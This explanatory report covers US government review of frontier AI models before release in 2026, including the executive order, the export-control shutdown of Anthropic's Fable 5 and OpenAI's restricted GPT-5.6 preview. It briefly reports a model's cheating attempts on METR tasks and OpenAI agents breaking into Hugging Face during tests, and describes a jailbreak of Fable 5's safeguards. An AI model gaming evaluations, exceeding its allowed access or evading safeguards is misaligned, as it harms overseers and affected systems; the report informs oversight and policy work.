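# Government access to AI models before release: should review become a standing process?

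## What does it mean for a government to have access to an AI model before release?

In a pre-release review, an AI model is examined by or for a government before the developer offers it to the public. These reviews mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time, because officials fear that such models could help people break into computer networks or make weapons. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that, at the US government's request, its new models would go first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that this kind of "government access process" should not become "the long-term default", and that it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

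The remark about the long-term default raises the question of whether an arrangement improvised for one model ends with that model or becomes normal practice. The remark about a repeatable process raises the more practical questions of which models a government would regularly review, with what tests, for how long, and what would happen when a model did badly. The two remarks are compatible. OpenAI complained that the preview kept its tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems, but it did not object to government testing, which it had accepted from two governments for some time.

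The word "access" causes some of the confusion because it can mean that officials get to use a model to test it, or that they have a say in who else gets to use it. Before June 2026, governments that tested models usually had no say over the developer's customers.

### The stages of a release

A frontier model reaches people in steps, so "before release" can refer to more than one stage. The developer's own staff use the model first. It may then go to trusted partners, organisations that receive it ahead of the public, often because they look after software that the model could be used to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped at this stage with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. It offered Mythos to around 40 companies and organisations, at least two of them in the federal government, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

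A limited preview is also a release to a short list of organisations, so the line between it and the trusted-partner stage is blurry. The two differ mainly in intent, because a preview is the start of a commercial rollout. OpenAI had already published prices for GPT‑5.6 when it opened the preview, and it expected to release the model to everyone else within weeks. The next stage is general availability, when anyone who signs up or pays can use the model through the developer's servers. Some developers go further and publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Developers cannot recall published weights, though they can patch or withdraw a model that runs only on their own servers.

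Developers skip stages, and one model can be at two stages at once. Axios reported in April that OpenAI was already releasing one version of a model widely with strong safeguards and a more permissive version to vetted defenders. Officials would learn rather little about the permissive version from testing the guarded one.

The timing of a review determines what it can prevent. Testing just before general availability may stop the public from misusing a model, but by then employees and partners have been using it, and a thief could have stolen it from the developer's servers. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It provides for voluntary testing for up to 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners, well before the public release.

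### What testers get to see

Testers can also have more or less access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people tend to conflate: access to the model, information about it, and time.

A tester with only the ordinary interface has the same access as a customer. If the model refuses to write an attack on a piece of software, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to or has learned to decline. The usual remedy is for the developer to supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and to disable the filters that screen questions and answers. The developer may also show the model's written reasoning, which helps the tester distinguish a refusal from a failure. All this still counts as black-box access, since the tester sees the model's inputs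 and outputs but not its internal workings. Even this level of access carries serious risk, because a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

Black-box testing can also miss rare but dangerous answers. If a model gives such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905), but a product with millions of users would produce it often. Grey-box access shows the tester the probability the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, so the tester can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. Grey-box testers may also train the model further on their own data, which can reveal abilities that questions alone do not. The risk for the developer is that outsiders can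 use those probabilities to infer the model's size and design.

White-box access lets testers examine a model's internal computations, where they could find dangerous abilities that no amount of questioning would reveal. It is also the riskiest kind of access for the developer, because a leak could let a competitor or a foreign intelligence service reconstruct parts of the model or even the weights. The developer can provide this access without handing over a copy of the model, by having testers work on its premises or through a special interface that keeps the weights on its servers.

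*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven risks of third-party access, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that lasts longer than it should. Google supported the work, which deals with private evaluators, so it does not settle how risky government testers are. One concern does apply to governments in particular. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, warns that federal systems become a target if they accumulate sensitive details from several companies.

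Officials can also ask for the developer's own test results. The developer might give only a yes-or-no assurance, which takes almost no effort to provide and is hard to check. For example, OpenAI once told METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. Full reports and transcripts are far more useful because they let an outsider see whether a low score reflects a real limit in the model's abilities or weak testing. However, they may contain hazardous material or trade secrets.

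Governments have received an intermediate level of access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving American and British testers versions of the company's models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, along with internal documents on known weaknesses. Testers could also see the scores that the company's filters gave each attack, which Charnock and colleagues would class as grey-box access. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the British testers prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and the use of its monitoring models, but neither this list nor Anthropic's includes model weights.

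Time is the scarcest of the three. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers mostly run the tests they already have and cannot build new ones or repeat those that failed. This seems right, though it relies on the accounts of evaluators, who would naturally like more time. During long tests, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

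### From notification to licence

A government may or may not be able to act on what it learns about a model. Its possible roles can be ranked by how much the developer gives up in each.

| Role of the government | What the developer does | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells officials that a model is coming and what it can do | Secrecy about its plans |
| Voluntary testing | Lends the model to government testers under an agreement it can leave | Staff time, and sole knowledge of the model's weaknesses |
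| Testing with a waiting period | Holds the release until a set time has passed | Control of the release date, and some sales and lead over rivals |
| Approval required by law | Releases only after officials agree | The final decision |

Some forms of access demand more of companies than others. Notification takes little effort. OpenAI, for example, showed officials its plans and the abilities of GPT‑5.6 before the launch. Voluntary testing takes staff time, and companies that take part under the executive order may also face what the Congressional Research Service calls "more probing questions" about how they designed and trained a model. But they can still release the model on the day they chose, whatever the testers find.

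The effect of a waiting period depends mostly on whether it ends automatically. A company can plan around a fixed wait of 30 days. If officials can extend the wait for as long as they have doubts, the developer needs their approval to release, even if nobody calls it that. White House officials were aware of this distinction. In May 2026, some of them wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), while a formal government review was also among the options. The order that followed asks for access and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

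Developers can also lose control over who their customers are, which the ladder does not capture well. Under the order, they can "collaborate" with the government to pick the trusted partners. Two people told CNBC that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which organisations could have the newest models, a decision that companies had previously made (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, because developers may act as if they need permission even when no law requires it, which is known as de facto licensing. Telling this apart from voluntary cooperation requires knowing what happens to a company that refuses, which the wording of an agreement does not reliably show.

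Another weakness of voluntary access is that a developer can refuse it. Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September 2026, from Britain's testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried a report that the White House had asked the two companies to hold new models back from the British so that it could first make sure American systems were secure. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended the voluntary system in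 August but would not rule out putting it into law.

### The testing bodies and their agreements

Voluntary testing by governments began as an international project. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, ten countries, the EU and a group of companies agreed that government bodies would test new models before and after deployment. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* gives the full list.

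Britain moved first, through its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute had begun testing models before deployment by February 2024, according to its own timeline. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and that it published its findings six days later. UK AISI can test models and publish its findings, but it has no power to stop a release.

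The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, started in the Commerce Department, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency. On 29 August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models "prior to and following" their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It planned to work closely with the British institute on its feedback to the companies. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and turned its work towards national security.

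Two other American bodies became involved in 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, held two meetings with industry in the spring about the dangers of models like Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The June order directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA director sets the threshold, while a different body, CAISI, did the technical work of evaluating GPT‑5.6, according to Quartz (2026). Outsiders can see little of how these roles fit together. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework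 it finalised in August.

CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI on 5 May 2026, and had also renegotiated its older partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say how many of these took place before release, so the figure does not show how much pre-release review CAISI has done. NIST also said that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

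The new agreements fulfilled a July 2025 pledge to vet models for national security risks, and Microsoft signed a similar agreement with UK AISI, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. They also extended coverage to several leading developers that the 2024 agreements had left out. The Congressional Research Service observes that the 2024 agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests. On what the government could do about a bad result, NIST mentioned sharing information and "voluntary product improvements", but no power to delay a release.

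## How did the US government come to hold back two companies' models in June 2026?

Within two months of CAISI's new agreements, the government had held back models from two companies, using an export-control order against Anthropic and an informal request to OpenAI. Officials had been worried since April, when Mythos turned out to be extremely good at finding flaws in software.

### From Mythos to an executive order

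On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), this general-purpose model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker crash a system or break into it, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos also found a way to combine several flaws in the core of Linux that would let someone with an ordinary account take over the whole machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering.

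The same skill is useful to the people who maintain the software. Anthropic therefore limited Mythos to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could patch their systems first. It did not plan to offer this version to the public, and it wanted better safeguards before releasing any model this capable. The warning came from Anthropic, about its own product, but officials took the danger seriously. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, largely because such attacks could damage the financial system.

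By May the White House had drafted an executive order that would give the government early access to such models. Accounts of the draft differ on whether that access would last a minimum or a maximum of 90 days. Sources told Axios that developers would share their models at least 90 days before public release (*Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models*). The Washington Times (2026), working from a draft that Politico had released, described a government preview of up to 90 days, before even partners received the models. Both accounts described the arrangement as voluntary.

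Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Lobbying against the order by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the president's former AI czar, David Sacks, played a key role, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. Sacks dropped his opposition once the window shrank to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The 30-day figure seems to have come from this bargaining, and there is no sign that anyone based it on how long the tests take.

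### Section 3 of the order

Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. Section 3, on frontier models, required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to set up a testing process within 60 days, by 1 August. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and for a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of learning how its model scored. The clause deals only with hacking, so a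 model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. It may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Some news reports wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. The order does not specify who decides if they disagree about a partner.

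Clause (c) is the disclaimer about mandatory licences. It also covers preclearance and permits, and it applies to developing and publishing models as well as releasing them. Though broad, it only limits what officials can read into section 3. Under section 5, departments keep any authority they have under other laws, including the export-control laws that the Commerce Department administers. Section 5 also provides that the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

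The order does not cover what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or if the testers and the developer disagree about a flaw. According to the Brennan Center, the developer could apparently go ahead, knowing that it might face legal and financial retaliation. In June these problems were still hypothetical, because the agencies had not yet built the process. The order had given them 60 days to build it, and both of the cases that followed fell within that period.

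### The directive against Anthropic

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The two sides also clashed over who could use Mythos. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. By then, according to the Post,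 the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with smaller AI systems called classifiers checking for dangerous requests. When a classifier blocked a question about hacking, an older, weaker model answered instead. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company also says that testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. So some pre-release review had taken place, and by Anthropic's account it gave no reason to delay the launch.

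Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

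Anthropic and the administration describe 12 June differently. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. An official said that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. Sacks wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Much of this is compatible, since Amodei did argue that the bypass was narrow, and officials could easily have heard that as a refusal. The two sides mainly disagree about how much warning and evidence Anthropic received before the deadline.

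In the directive, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The directive was an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence, and its legal basis is disputed.

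Lutnick's order did not mention American users, but they lost the models too. Export-control officials treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered foreign residents, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

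Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the company, the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

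#### Was the jailbreak serious?

Anthropic later tested whether other models could produce the same results as the jailbreak. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for the single exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but some outsiders took its side. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had been shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

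The government's side also has a reasonable argument. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, so only the safeguards kept the public from using its full hacking abilities. A small hole in them might lead to a bigger one, which would be more dangerous in this model than in a weaker one. An administration official made a similar point to Axios, saying that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. But according to Anthropic, Amazon's report did not show anyone reaching the model's full hacking abilities. The government has not published evidence that anyone did.

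Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision to Congress in July, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He named CAISI as the body that assesses models, and said his bureau had not needed the multi-department review that licence applications go through. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested its safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to tell which evaluation Kessler meant. CAISI might have judged the remaining risk too high despite strong safeguards, but only its report could show whether it did.

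On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). It requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the department had held every model to the same standard, what criteria it would use to restore access, and who would decide.

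#### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without a deal. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. The list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Officials presumably let the version with fewer safeguards return first because they knew who would be using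 it.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

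Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help with the tests. It was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad, so some of them still lacked access after the controls ended.

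Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Under its proposal, a jailbreak is more serious if it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools do not, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use, and is easy to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first criterion. In June, however, Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious it was.

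### The limited preview of GPT‑5.6

OpenAI's case involved far less open conflict. The company showed GPT‑5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

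The request came from two parts of the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Altman also spoke on 24 June to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. His concern with approval is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary process.

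In a memo to staff the same day, 25 June, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". He also wrote that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". The company put this more strongly in public the next day.

The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. OpenAI's descriptions of the government's role varied. Altman referred to approval in his memo, while in the public announcement OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said it supplied names and officials gave feedback. These could all describe the same process. It remains unclear whether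 OpenAI could have admitted a company after officials objected, and knowing that would tell us the most about the government's role.

The model was safe enough to release with safeguards by OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI said that GPT‑5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, did not reach the "Cyber Critical" level in the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, but unlike the government, it had published a threshold and a result.

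The private evaluator METR also published its findings on the day the preview opened. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) put the figure for Sol at about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It warned that the measurement was very uncertain, but because the numbers were public, outsiders could judge the problem for themselves.

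CAISI carried out further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." The timing and scope of releases, the official added, "rest entirely with the companies" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). OpenAI itself said that it had received a green light from government leadership, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

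GPT‑5.6 became generally available on 9 July. Altman said that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration. He did not say what they were, so other developers could not learn much from OpenAI's experience. He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly because OpenAI now understood the process.

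### The two cases compared

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Export-control directive, with criminal and civil penalties | Request from the White House |
| Stated reason | None in the directive; officials later cited the jailbreak | "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source |
| Days of restriction | 18 under export controls; 14 for approved users of Mythos 5 | 13, from limited preview to general release |
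| Government test result published? | No | No |
| Who decided | Lutnick signed the directive and the letters easing it | Two White House offices made the request; the White House says the company decided |

The Anthropic case was a recall, since Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. A government review before release might have found the jailbreak, but the earlier testers evidently either missed it or did not consider it a reason to stop. The government acted on GPT‑5.6 before the public had the model, so OpenAI did not have to withdraw a working product from its customers.

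The request to OpenAI carried no penalties, yet it held back OpenAI's model for nearly as long as the directive held back Anthropic's. The directive probably made the request harder to refuse. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios after Fable went offline. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. But OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the directive, so fear cannot fully explain why it complied.

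Neither company had a known test it could try to pass. The classified benchmark was not due until August, and "Mythos-like" is a comparison with another model that doesn't define which abilities matter or how much of them is too much. The government had no deadline either. Lutnick's directive was open-ended, and the "couple of weeks" in Altman's memo was only a hope. OpenAI had spent about a month showing officials the model before the 13-day preview began, so its dealings with the government lasted longer than the 30 days of access in the executive order.

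Neither company received a written decision with public reasons. Lutnick's letters to Anthropic imposed and removed restrictions without giving the test results behind them. For GPT‑5.6, the government published neither its request nor a clearance, and it denied that there had been any clearance to give. CAISI was able to publish assessments when it wanted to. On 8 July, the day before GPT‑5.6's general release, it finished assessing GLM‑5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could already download. It published the findings, including a comparison of GLM‑5.2's hacking abilities with those of an American model.

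## What does the framework of August 2026 ask for, and is it voluntary?

In June, neither company knew what test it needed to pass. The executive order gave officials until 1 August to set up a process, and on 3 August a White House official said they had finished on time. The official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models it covers and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments.

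Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August, or heard about it, and spoke anonymously to reporters. They relied largely on memory. Officials had shown companies a draft, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on it, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final text, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. The published accounts agree on the main points, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because reporters may have spoken to the same few people and some articles rely on earlier ones.

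### What the framework contains

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release. Neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. One source told Axios that the government was basically saying to developers, "you know what I mean".

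This doesn't match the order, which makes coverage depend on a classified measure of hacking ability. If the accounts are right, the framework could cover the biological dangers that the order leaves out. It would also exclude every open model, whatever its hacking ability, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Officials may intend the classified threshold to determine which closed models count, and the looser wording only to indicate when developers should get in touch. But the order lets agencies decide how much of that threshold to share, so a developer might still not know whether its model is covered.

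| | Executive order of 2 June | Framework, as people familiar with it described it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Timing | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days of review before release, on a version close to the public one |
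| Who is in charge | The NSA director decides which models count, after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, which the framework was to supply | High-security storage, limits on staff access, and detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Trusted partners | The developer may choose them together with the government | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

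Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes sense if they want to test the safeguards in the public version, and the dispute over Fable 5 was entirely about safeguards. But the order counts its 30 days back from the release to trusted partners. A developer that gave its partners a model a month before the public launch would have to submit it about two months before that launch, when the final safeguards might not exist. Officials could test the near-final version later, but by then the partners would already have the model.

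The limits on staff access are ambiguous too. Axios reported that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", without saying whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would go much further than the order, because a company would have to limit its own use of its best model for up to a month, possibly while its engineers were using that model to build the next one. It seems more likely that the rule applies to government employees, because the order told officials to deal with insider risk when the government has access to a model, and a company would want secure storage and access logs from an outside tester. Only the framework's text could confirm which reading is correct.

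Spreading the review across several offices helps because no single agency knows about hacking, biological weapons and export controls. But it also leaves a company unsure whose approval counts, as OpenAI was in June when it was dealing with two White House offices, CAISI and the Commerce Secretary.

The framework also has no process for telling the public about harm a model causes before its release. That gap mattered by August because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during tests that involved an unreleased model. A review of a nearly finished product would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

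### The dispute over secrecy

The order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" something merely because it was unclassified. That is a claim of discretion over what to publish, and it gives no reason to think that publication would be dangerous.

A better argument for secrecy applies to the test questions and the threshold. If the questions were public, developers could train their models on them, and if the threshold were public, a company could tune a model to score just below it. Procedural rules, such as how long officials have, who decides, and what happens after a bad result, create neither problem, so the government could publish them and keep the tests secret.

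The secrecy also means that companies outside the meeting, researchers and allied governments would have to guess how the administration planned to apply one of its main AI policies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The official had said that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft, and Meta and Nvidia were at the meeting. However, a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room. Firms that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models as "government-approved", though other observers thought that developers outside the framework would benefit from fewer hurdles.

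Critics on the left and right objected to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for enforceable federal rules on AI, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and said it "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public view. Publishing the framework would address their shared complaint, but Thierer would presumably still want less regulation and the nonprofit more.

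Several senators also wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The left-leaning think tank urged Congress to hold hearings after its August recess.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often sues the government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and went to court to get it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy soon handed over 132 pages, but almost everything of interest was blacked out. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the pages showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany,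 expected the two sides to agree a schedule for further records "very soon". By then the suit had not produced the framework itself.

The suit could still succeed. The Act lets agencies withhold internal deliberations, which may cover drafts and emails about the framework, but courts are less willing to let them withhold a policy they have adopted and apply on that ground. Officials could rely on other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets and classified information. But they have described the framework as unclassified, so they would have trouble withholding all of it as classified.

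### How officials have used their influence since July

The government was influencing who got early access before the framework existed. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July, Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of partners for their cybersecurity models needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The claim comes from two people who spoke to CNBC. If they are right, officials were still approving Anthropic's partners at least two weeks after the formal restriction ended on 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the export controls. The threat to restore the controls still stood, however, and Anthropic had promised to work with the government on future releases.

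#### Testing in America before Britain

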